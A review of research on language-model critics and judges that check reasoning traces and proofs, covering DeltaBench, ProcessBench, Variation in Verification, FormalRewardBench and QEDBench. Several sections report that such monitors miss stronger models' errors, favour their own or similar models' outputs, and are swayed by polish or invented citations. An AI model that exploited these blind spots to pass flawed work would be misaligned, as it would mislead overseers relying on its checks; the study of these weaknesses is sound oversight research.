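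The process reward models' results depend heavily on the threshold for calling a section faulty. The main results count a section as faulty if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average. With a different, fixed threshold, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 46.5%, above GPT-4-turbo. He and colleagues consider that figure inflated, because the threshold forces a fixed proportion of sections to fail.

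The critics of 2026 improved on the old record by only three to seven points, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to their prompt and their treatment of inherited errors. The averages they report for all sections pooled together imply how often each critic accepted faulty sections and rejected sound ones. GPT-5.4 accepted 37.5% of the faulty sections and rejected about 39% of the sound ones. Opus 4.6 accepted 49% and rejected 31%. The best single copy of gpt-oss-120b accepted 56.5% and rejected 22.5%. All three have a balanced accuracy between 59% and 62%, so they differ mainly in strictness. The pooled rates may exaggerate false rejection, because they include anything a critic flags after the last annotated section, which DeltaBench's own scoring ignores.

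Part of the difficulty comes from the labels. DeltaBench's scoring program treats sections that the annotators found unhelpful as errors, so a critic that lists only real mistakes can't get full marks. It is also unclear what counts as an error in a text that corrects itself. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the statements in a trace depend on each other, 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the generator had abandoned that line of thought. Under the critic prompt in *OPV*, a wrong step counts as correct if the generator later repairs it. A critic that follows this rule would label such steps differently from one that flags every false statement.

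GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are no longer the strongest models. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked the errors in traces that had led to wrong answers, and a second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled positions as errors. That rate is far higher than the precision of about 43% in the table, but the traces were different, a model checked the errors, and checking only flagged positions can't reveal the errors that the critic missed.

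He et al. also found that all three generators were worse at critiquing their own traces than the other models' traces. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 was 36% lower on its own traces. They interpret this as a basic weakness in self-checking, but R1's mistakes may just be harder to spot, as with Gemini's proofs in Hard2Verify.

### Does detection fall with length?

In DeltaBench, critics did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, and every critic's F1 was markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. The process reward models, which score one section at a time, had F1 scores that varied less with trace length but were lower overall.

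A critic's F1 can fall as traces get longer even if its skill stays the same. Suppose a critic finds 60% of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, whatever the length of the trace. If a trace has 5 sections and one is faulty, the critic makes on average 0.6 correct flags and 0.4 wrong ones, so its precision is 60%. If a trace has 20 sections and one is faulty, it makes on average 0.6 correct flags and 1.9 wrong ones, and its precision is 24%. Its F1, pooled over many traces, drops from 60% to 34%.

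Longer solutions also give the critic more text to read, usually address harder problems, and have more places to go wrong. Together, the studies since DeltaBench partly support the claim that detection falls with length. Critics get worse at identifying the faulty step as solutions grow to dozens of steps, but they don't reliably get worse at noticing that a solution is faulty.

Critics can now name the faulty step in short solutions fairly easily. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a critic tested on 200 ProcessBench solutions from the two easier sets named the exact first wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 clean ones. Most recent measurements on longer material come from agents, models that carry out a task through many actions, so the critic reads a log of actions instead of an argument. *Locating Hidden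 Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models on such logs, and *DeFA* (2026) compared methods for finding the decisive mistake in a failed run. *OSReward* (2026) tested critics that judge from screenshots whether an agent has finished a task on a computer.

| Study | Measure | Shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* | Exact faulty step named | 63.2% (science tasks) | At most 26.8% (software tasks) |
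| *DeFA*, best method | Exact faulty step named | 45.8% (11–32 steps) | 17.2% (33–130 steps) |
| *OSReward*, eight critics pooled | Failed tasks accepted | 20% (up to 16 steps) | 37% (over 16 steps) |

None of these comparisons fully controls for difficulty. Science tasks differ from software tasks in more than length, although the researchers also found the largest errors on the longest logs within each kind of task. The computer-use critics saw only the last five screenshots, which often can't show whether a long task was completed, so their higher false acceptance rate comes from missing evidence. A critic that guesses at random has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right step in a 10-step log but only a 1 in 100 chance in a 100-step log.

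Detecting that a run has failed does not follow the same pattern. In the six-model study, command-line logs were as long as the software logs, but critics detected failure in them much more reliably, with an F1 of about 88% versus 70%. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) studied failures in teams of agents and found that even success at identifying the faulty step had no consistent relation to log length on one of two datasets, though on the other the task became particularly hard in very long logs.

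Wang and colleagues collected 1,920 mathematical reasoning traces by one generator on problems from AIME, an American school competition. The traces averaged about 13,000 tokens, three times the DeltaBench average. A jury of four open models found at least one error in 372 of the 384 traces with a wrong answer (97%). AIME answers are whole numbers, so a critic can check them by solving the problems, as on much of ProcessBench, but it can't check a proof this way.

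### Experiments that hold difficulty fixed

Artificial chains of reasoning provide the cleanest control for difficulty. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses chains of up to 50 steps, each of which applies one simple rule, such as deriving C6 from SG. The critic gets the list of rules with one removed. The step that uses the missing rule is wrong, and so is every step after it, because they all depend on it. No step is harder than any other, but when GPT-4o-mini was used as a critic in seven different ways, its scores still fell to between 30% and 40% on long chains.

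Most of the drop comes from inherited errors, which are steps counted as wrong only because they rely on an earlier mistake. In one example, the critic rejected the step with the missing rule but accepted the next one, which applied a valid rule to the unsupported result. Such a critic misses more of these steps as the chain gets longer, even though it has found the actual mistake and would reject the whole chain. When the researchers inserted a bad step that no later step relied on, the critic that reads the whole chain at once made no mistakes on the short chains they tested.

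You et al. avoid the problem by checking each step only against earlier steps that have passed. A step that fails is no longer used as a premise, so any step that depends on it fails too. This method stayed at 89% or above on chains of up to 50 steps. They also tried to separate the effects of chain length and irrelevant material, and concluded that length did more harm. For the critic that reads everything at once, the evidence for this is thin. When chains grew from three steps to five, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 in one set of tests but rose from 0.77 to 0.88 in another.

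The same study compares two ways for a critic to read the same solutions. On a sample of DeltaBench traces, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.38 when it judged the whole trace in one pass and 0.70 when it judged one step at a time, with all the earlier steps as premises. These scores are not comparable with those of He and colleagues, which are averaged differently. On the shorter solutions of *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for process reward models, the single pass did slightly better, at 0.64 against 0.60. Judging a lot of text at once therefore seems to hurt this critic, although some of its low score on DeltaBench comes from returning the wrong number of verdicts. The small model Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from judging step by step.

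Barkallah and colleagues saw a similar benefit on olympiad proofs. They rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks, so that a critic could check a claim without rereading the whole proof. The critic caught about the same share of wrong steps as it did in the original proofs, but it rejected more of the wrong proofs and more often found every error in a proof. With eight runs per proof, it also falsely flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

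Problem difficulty also affects how accurately critics judge solutions. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), two reasoning models used as critics were more likely to accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones when the problems were easier.

### Early errors and late errors

The position of an error has a less consistent effect than the length of the solution. In PRMBench, leading commercial models caught early and late errors about equally well, while process reward models did gradually better on later ones. *MPBench* (2025) uses problems with images. In one of its tests, the error's position hardly affected how well models judged single steps, though they sometimes did better later in the solution. In the other, models got worse at choosing the right path through a solution as the error came later.

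Critics also tend to place errors too late in a solution. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), o3-mini and a Qwen process reward model reported errors at clearly later positions than the true ones. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) suggests that a wrong step can look plausible until a later step exposes its consequences, so a critic that reads in order rejects the later step. In a longer solution, more steps can separate the mistake from the point where it shows.

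### Why length can also raise false rejection

Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, its false alarms are independent, and it fails a solution if it rejects any step. A correct solution with n steps then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the false rejection rate is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. It would then reject about 18% of correct 10-step solutions and about 64% of correct 50-step solutions. To keep the false rejection rate for 50-step solutions below 10%, it could wrongly reject only about 0.2% of correct steps.

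False alarms also make a critic look better on wrong solutions. If one step is wrong, and the critic catches it half the time and wrongly flags each correct step 2% of the time, it accepts a 10-step solution with probability 0.5 × 0.98⁹, or 42%, and a 50-step one with probability 0.5 × 0.98⁴⁹, or 19%. It rejects the longer solution more often only because there are more correct steps to flag by mistake. This may be one reason why critics' ability to notice that a solution is wrong declines less with length than their ability to locate the error.

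In practice, false alarms are not independent. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for inspecting reasoning traces that sometimes rejected a correct step and then rejected the steps that depended on it. These follow-on rejections made up 44% of its false alarms. When false alarms cluster like this, fewer correct solutions are rejected. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 5.6% of correct steps on Hard2Verify. If those errors were independent, it would have failed about 40% of correct nine-step proofs, but it failed 14%. Some of its false alarms probably fell in proofs that were wrong elsewhere, which may also explain part of the gap.

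The AIME traces averaged 154 steps. If a critic raised false alarms independently at a rate of 2% per step, it would reject about 96% of correct solutions of that length. The jury flagged at least one error in 505 of the 1,536 traces with a right answer, or 33%. Some of those flags mark real slips that the generator later corrected.

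## Mistakes by stronger models are harder to catch

Whether a critic finds an error depends on which model made it, as well as on how long the solution is. *Variation in Verification*, by a team based mainly at Salesforce, studied this with 15 models, each as both generator and critic. They were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

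The models answered 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks, including 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that tested reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered each question 64 times, and its pass rate on a question is the share of those answers that were right. A generator's strength is its average pass rate over all the questions in a domain. A question's difficulty is the average of the generators' pass rates on it, so a higher value means an easier question.

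The researchers then drew eight of the 64 solutions, four right and four wrong where possible, and had every critic judge every generator's solutions. Each critic worked without a reference and wrote an explanation, then a verdict on the whole solution. A solution counted as right if its final answer was right.

### Easy problems and right answers

The researchers sorted the problems in each domain into four equal groups by difficulty. In all three domains, critics accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier. The share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend.

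The team's explanation is that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a color, and returning either of those two makes the contents match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as critic, rejected the solution because it thought Bob must return the exact ball Alice gave him. It gave the answer as 1/5, though its own argument would have led to 1/6.

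To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's critiques of correct solutions. It checked whether GPT-4o had worked out its own answer and, if so, whether that work contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a solution contained such a mistake.

That leaves most of the false rejections unexplained, and some of them may be justified. A solution with a correct final answer counts as correct here even if its reasoning is flawed, so rejecting it for that flaw counts as a false rejection. ProcessBench found such flaws much more often in correct answers to olympiad problems than in correct answers to grade-school problems, so the rise in false rejections on hard problems is probably smaller than it looks.

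Comparing answers can even make a critic worse than a coin toss. Let s be the chance that the critic solves the problem, and m the chance that, if it fails, it gives the same wrong answer as the generator. A critic that only compares answers would accept

- right solutions with probability s
- wrong solutions with probability (1 − s) × m

If a question has three options and the critic never solves it, s is 0 and m is 1/2 for random errors. The critic then rejects every right solution and half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, m falls to 1/9 and balanced accuracy rises to about 44%. The researchers use this to explain why critics scored below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning questions, some of which have only three options.

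In mathematics, critics accept many wrong solutions, especially from strong generators. A critic that only compared its own answer with the solution's would accept few of them, because two models rarely reach the same wrong number by chance.

### Strong generators make fewer obvious mistakes

In mathematics, the critic Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the critics showed the same pattern in all three domains. They also accepted slightly more of the right solutions from stronger generators, so part of the effect is general leniency towards strong models' work, but acceptance rose much more for wrong solutions than for right ones.

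Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, which could have distorted this comparison. The researchers therefore used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once and took one wrong solution per problem from each generator.

They suggest that weak generators make mistakes that are easier to spot. In one example, the problem is to find the probability that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. The sum is even if both numbers are 2 or both are odd, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the case with an odd sum and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o forgot the case where both numbers are 2 and answered 25/36. Its solution didn't contradict itself, so Qwen had no obvious reason to solve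 the problem independently. Qwen repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the answer.

GPT-4.1-mini then checked a large sample of wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and a missing final answer. These errors were rarer in the wrong solutions of stronger generators. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that critics depend on surface errors. A more direct test would remove every solution with a surface error, then compare the critics' catch rates on strong and weak generators' solutions.

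*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) examined proofs that models wrote as code. Weaker models made mostly syntactic errors, which break the rules of the notation. The strongest models, particularly Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, made mostly semantic errors, which concern what the proof claims.

Mistakes in the answer keys could also widen the gap. If a key is wrong, every generator's answer is marked wrong, and the strongest generators are the most likely to have given the true answer. A critic that accepts their solutions then appears to miss errors. Restricting the comparison to problems that every generator got wrong at least once does not remove these cases. The researchers rechecked mismatched answers with several programs and two language models, but this catches differences in format, not mistakes in the key. Still, a few bad keys are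 unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points, and the weakest generator's errors were also the easiest to catch in Hard2Verify, which relies on expert labels.

### When solving ability helps a critic

A model's balanced accuracy as a critic rises almost linearly with its pass rate when results are averaged over all problems, but the relationship is different when the problems are split by difficulty. The table compares Qwen3-32B with one weaker or smaller critic in each of three groups of mathematics problems. All figures are approximate.

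| Difficulty of the problems | Pass rate of the other critic | Pass rate of Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B's lead in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.2 to 0.3) | 40% | 60% | Almost none |
| Medium (0.4 to 0.5) | 50% | 80% | 5 points |
| Easy (0.9 to 1.0) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10 points |

On hard problems, even the best critics fail too often for their answers to be reliable, and the researchers think that reliable checking needs an ability none of these models had. On easy problems, both critics can find the answer, so the difference in how well they check must come from something other than solving ability, such as noticing a missing case in a solution that reads well. Solving and checking are most regularly linked on medium problems, but even there a 30-point lead in solving came with a lead of only about 5 points in checking.

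### Choosing among sampled answers

When a critic filters a generator's solutions, the gain is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. The critic's true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong solutions it rejects, is lower on strong generators' work, and this has a large effect on the gain.

Suppose a weak generator is right half the time, and a critic accepts 90% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 3, so 75% of the accepted solutions are right. Now suppose a strong generator is right 80% of the time, and the critic accepts 95% of its right solutions and 80% of its wrong ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, so about 83% of the accepted solutions are right. The strong generator's lead in accuracy is 30 points before the critic filters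 the solutions and about 8 points afterward.

*Variation in Verification* found that filtering solutions with a critic usually narrowed the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator by 30% to 50% across whole domains. The clearest case was on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, where Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B before GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions and only 2.5 points behind afterward.

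On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it wrote the solutions itself. The small model Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its critic. GPT-4o produced 193 tokens on average when checking a solution and 482 when writing one, so using it only as a critic is cheaper for anyone who can run the small model themselves. However, Qwen3-4B was already close to GPT-4o on these problems, and the critic added only 1.6 points.

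A stronger critic does not always give better results. The researchers compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B and found little difference between them on the easiest and hardest problems, or when the generator was strong. Both critics recognize correct solutions to the easiest problems, neither judges the hardest problems well, and both miss most of the errors strong generators make. In all these cases, either critic raised the share of correct solutions by about 10 percentage points at most. On language-reasoning questions answered by the strongest generator, both critics accepted more than half of the wrong solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

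The practical advice is to test the critic and generator as a pair. Using half of the problems, the researchers measured Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy on solutions by Gemma models of three sizes and chose the generator whose solutions it judged most accurately. This was the 2-billion-parameter model for easy problems, the 9-billion one for medium problems and the 27-billion one for hard problems. On the other half, each choice gave good accuracy for the computing it required.

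### Critics from the same family

When a strong model checks its own work, it is checking the work of a strong generator, and it may also share that generator's blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks, including arithmetic word problems, Sudoku and factual questions. It compared models checking their own solutions with models checking solutions from other models in the same family and from other families.

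Checking helped least when critics checked their own solutions and most when they checked solutions from other model families. Critics that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the solutions using lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and found that critics accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own.

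They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and reasons. Post-training raised accuracy at generating solutions by 35.4% for the Qwen3 models and 8.2% for the older Qwen2.5 models. It also made both groups more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, but better at critiquing solutions from other model families.

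One reason may be that the newer models already check their work as they solve, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

These results don't separate the effect of a shared family from the effect of a strong generator. The average for other families includes many weak generators, whose errors are easier to spot and whose low accuracy leaves more room for improvement. The study also defines families loosely, since its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained.

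*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did separate the two effects, though on a different kind of task. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote each one. The analysis accounted for some critics being more lenient than others and some generators' errors being harder to spot. All six critics were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a critic that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

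Solving the problem again did not help much. When the models answered a question a second time without seeing their first, wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. In the terms used above, m is high when a model checks itself, so comparing its two answers usually won't reveal the mistake.

Choosing a different model as the critic reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine critics grade answers by 39 models without reference answers. They also measured how often each critic and generator gave the same answers, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. All nine critics gave higher scores to generators more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67%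 of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more similar mistakes among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. A critic from another company may therefore be less independent of a leading generator than it seems.

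*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) offers a counterexample. Models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families answered questions using source texts in which the researchers had planted false claims. Each model then judged all three models' answers. The table shows how many answers each critic flagged among those that adopted a false claim.

| Critic | Errors caught in GPT's answers | Errors caught in Grok's answers | Errors caught in Gemini's answers |
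|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Gemini caught more errors in its own answers than either of the other critics did, and GPT did about as well as Grok on GPT's answers. But the mistakes came from the source texts rather than the generators' own reasoning, so a generator and its critic had no particular reason to share them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a paper on shared blind spots in repeated checks, therefore argues that researchers should test critics on errors the generator makes naturally.

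A model can still improve on its own work if the check brings in something new. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a checking system for long tasks, lists several ways to do this: the critic can compare several attempts that disagree, concentrate on a single claim, or look up a source that the generator didn't consult. Jin and colleagues tried a version of this on the medical images by having the model turn two conflicting answers into one specific question about the image, then answer it without seeing either answer. This reversed 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

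### Newer models and other kinds of work

Most of the models in *Variation in Verification* date from 2024 and early 2025, so its exact rates are weak evidence about the critics of late 2026. The researchers repeated parts of the study with two Qwen3 models in their long-reasoning mode, with the much larger Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts, one telling the critic to solve the problem first. In every case, critics still caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

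The pattern also appears in code. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) gave critics one correct and one incorrect program from the same generator and asked which was better, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve critics averaged 69.3% accuracy on programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on programs by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 12 did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Problem difficulty may explain part of this, because each pair requires a problem that the generator sometimes gets wrong, and stronger generators fail on harder problems.

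*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, mid-2026) found that stronger models make fewer reasoning errors when writing university-level proofs but still overlook many such errors when critiquing proofs.

The gap matters particularly for people who train a critic once and keep using it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained critics to pick the right solution from a pair. The training solutions came from four older models that solved between 17% and 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems. Every critic, regardless of training method, was less accurate on solutions by five newer models that solved between 42% and 50%. Training on the stronger models' solutions improved the results, and those critics judged the weaker models' solutions at least about as well as critics trained on the weaker models did.

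## Wrong proofs that look right: planted errors and false theorems

Strong generators' mistakes may be hard to catch partly because the surrounding text has few obvious slips. To test how much a proof's appearance sways a critic, researchers can plant errors in a proof known to be correct and see whether the critic notices. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) did this in *FormalRewardBench* with proofs written for the proof checker Lean, so nobody had to grade them by hand.

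### Lean proofs made wrong in five ways

The team used MiniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems stated in Lean. They took correct proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, an open model that specializes in Lean, and paired them with wrong ones. There are 250 pairs, 50 for each of five kinds of wrong proof, and Claude Opus 4.5 helped to produce all five:

- Minimal change: Opus alters one small thing in a correct proof. In one example, the proof derives a < c from h1 (a < b) and h2 (b < c). The wrong version uses h2 and h1 in the opposite order, so the rule no longer fits.
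- Added justification: Opus takes a wrong proof by a specialist prover and adds comments that explain each line as if it were right.
- Python: Opus writes a Python program for the problem instead of a Lean proof.
- Forced mistake: Opus writes a proof with a typical model error, such as citing the rule 0 + n = n where the proof needs n + 0 = n.
- Verbose proof: Opus writes a long, elaborate proof with many intermediate claims, and it fails.

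Apart from the Python programs, every wrong proof had to be well-formed Lean and fail Lean's check for a nontrivial reason. Only the minimal changes and forced mistakes are planted errors in the strict sense. The comments are added to mistakes that provers made on their own. The prompt for verbose proofs asks only for a long, complex proof, and Lean's check then identifies the attempts that failed.

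The study reports how often critics ranked the right proof above the wrong one, not how often they accepted a proof. To succeed in the main test, a critic shown both proofs had to choose the right one twice, with the order reversed the second time. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how often the critic chose the wrong proof both times.

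| Critic | Minimal change | Added justification | Python | Forced mistake | Verbose | Wrong proof chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 72% | 50% | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 38% | 46% | 36% | 12% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 96% | 18% | 20% | 34% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 100% | 12% | 2% | 41% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 16% | 40% | 96% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
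| Gödel-V2-32B | 8% | 28% | 46% | 18% | 22% | 53% |

Selene, CompassJudger and RISE-Judge are models trained to compare answers. They nearly always notice that a Python program isn't a Lean proof, but they do very badly on verbose proofs. It would be easy to conclude that length impresses them. However, they do almost as badly on forced mistakes, which are not written to be long, so the difficulty may lie in the errors themselves. The effect of the added comments is also unclear, because the team did not test the same wrong proofs without them. (Comments and names can mislead judges of ordinary programs too.)

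Opus rarely chose the wrong proof in both orders. It failed mostly because its choice changed with the order. It chose the right proof 85.0% of the time when that proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. Opus may have had an advantage, since it wrote most of the wrong proofs. On the other hand, the figures by type for the two commercial models seem to count 16 pairs without a usable result as failures. Without those pairs, Opus's overall success rate is 59.8% instead of 56.0%.

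Gödel-V2-32B, a specialist prover, chose the wrong proof twice in more than half of the pairs. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers learn from correct proofs and so get little practice at finding errors. Some failures may also have more to do with Lean than with logic. In the n + 0 = n example, the theorem and the cited rule are both true, but the rule doesn't apply. A critic that doesn't know the names in Lean's library can miss this.

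### University proofs graded by people and by models

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It used 272 problems from ten subjects, at late undergraduate and early graduate level, reworded so that memorized solutions would help less. Five models each tried every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs.

Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers counted 0.9 or more as a pass, which allows a small oversight. A proof with a small but real error that doesn't affect the rest of the proof scored 0.75.

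Seven models then graded the same proofs using a rubric for each problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and human experts revised. The rubrics describe the steps that a good proof needs, so these judges had more help than a reference-free critic. The rates in this table come from the study, except the false rejection rates of GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which follow from the other rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection |
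|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The human experts failed 32.3% of the proofs, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of those, or 12.3% of all proofs. The other proofs it passed, 61.8% of the total, must be among the 67.7% that the experts passed. It therefore rejected about 9% of the proofs that the experts passed.

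DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but partly because its false rejections and false acceptances cancel out. It rejects more good proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro does and accepts slightly more bad ones. The false acceptance rates also include proofs that the experts scored at 0.75, and passing one of those is a much smaller mistake than passing a worthless proof.

The gap between the experts' scores and the judges' scores varied by subject. In combinatorics, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs 0.18 higher than the experts on average, and Llama 4 Maverick scored them 0.36 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts let those proofs skip routine steps that the judges required to be written out.

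One graph theory problem shows how a missing assumption, that a graph is connected, can go unnoticed. A plane graph is a network drawn without crossing lines, and its dual has one vertex for each region of the drawing and one edge for each original edge. The dual has as many regions as the original has vertices only if the original is connected. Two separate triangles have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 regions. Their dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so by Euler's formula it has 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 regions, not 6.

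All five solvers left out the condition, and the experts gave each proof 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge, gave one of the proofs 0.9 and praised its structure. It may have filled in the missing condition itself, as critics sometimes do with missing steps.

### When the theorem is false

One abstract algebra problem in the set asked for a proof of a false statement, and some solvers produced one by making up algebraic facts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof included the false claim that K[x, y], the ring of polynomials in x and y with coefficients in a field K, is a principal ideal domain. That would mean every ideal, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial, consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. But the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that contains both x and y. A single polynomial generating this ideal would have to divide both, so it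 would be a nonzero constant, and the ideal contains none.

Nearly all the model judges gave such proofs 0.9, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound and well-structured". The human graders gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof 0. They gave 0.25 to a proof in which OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute the statement but then concluded that it was true.

The instruction to grade only by the rubric may have contributed to the judges' mistake, because it gave them little reason to ask whether the theorem was true. Even so, a judge that checked each claim would have found the false one about K[x, y].

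The opposite case concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. The problem asked for a proof that the tree is unique exactly when two properties hold, but one direction of this claim is false. Some solvers gave a counterexample, and the judges marked them down for it. DeepSeek-V3 agreed that the counterexample was valid but gave 0.75 because the solver had not proved the statement. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9 for the same reason.

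Gonzalez and colleagues present this as judges penalizing the truth, but the human grades suggest that the solution also contained a real error. DeepSeek-V3 praised the solver for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness. When GPT-5 Pro made the same claim, a human grader called it wrong and gave the solution 0.25. If the grader was right, a solution like this deserved a low score, and the judges were still too generous. Either way, their stated reason for deducting points was wrong.

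Another problem was to construct a symmetrical Venn diagram from identical convex polygons, which is impossible for six or more sets. Llama 4 Maverick scored one supposed construction 0.9 and called it rigorous. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the object could not exist but still gave a score of 0.5. One human grader was also lenient, giving 0.75 to a solution they called wrong.

These are a few striking cases among 272 problems, so they don't show how often judges fail this way. But critics have made similar mistakes on research-level proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three ordinary critics on 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. All three repeatedly accepted invalid proofs that looked formally rigorous, partly because they couldn't reliably check the outside theorems the proofs cited. They also rejected valid proofs over minor points. A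 stricter procedure that checked every step rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

### Changing only the presentation

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether judges gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical notation. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, and there was no clear relation for GPT-5.2 Pro. These correlations account for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and good proofs may contain more notation anyway. Experiments that change the presentation while keeping the answer fixed are more informative.

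Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made wrong answers look better and right answers look plainer, then asked critics to choose between them. In one test, the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant. In another, the wrong answers had equations and step headings while the right ones were plain text. In a third, the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions. The table shows how often critics chose the right answer in each test of 500 pairs.

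| Critic | Confident tone | Polished formatting | Invented authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% |

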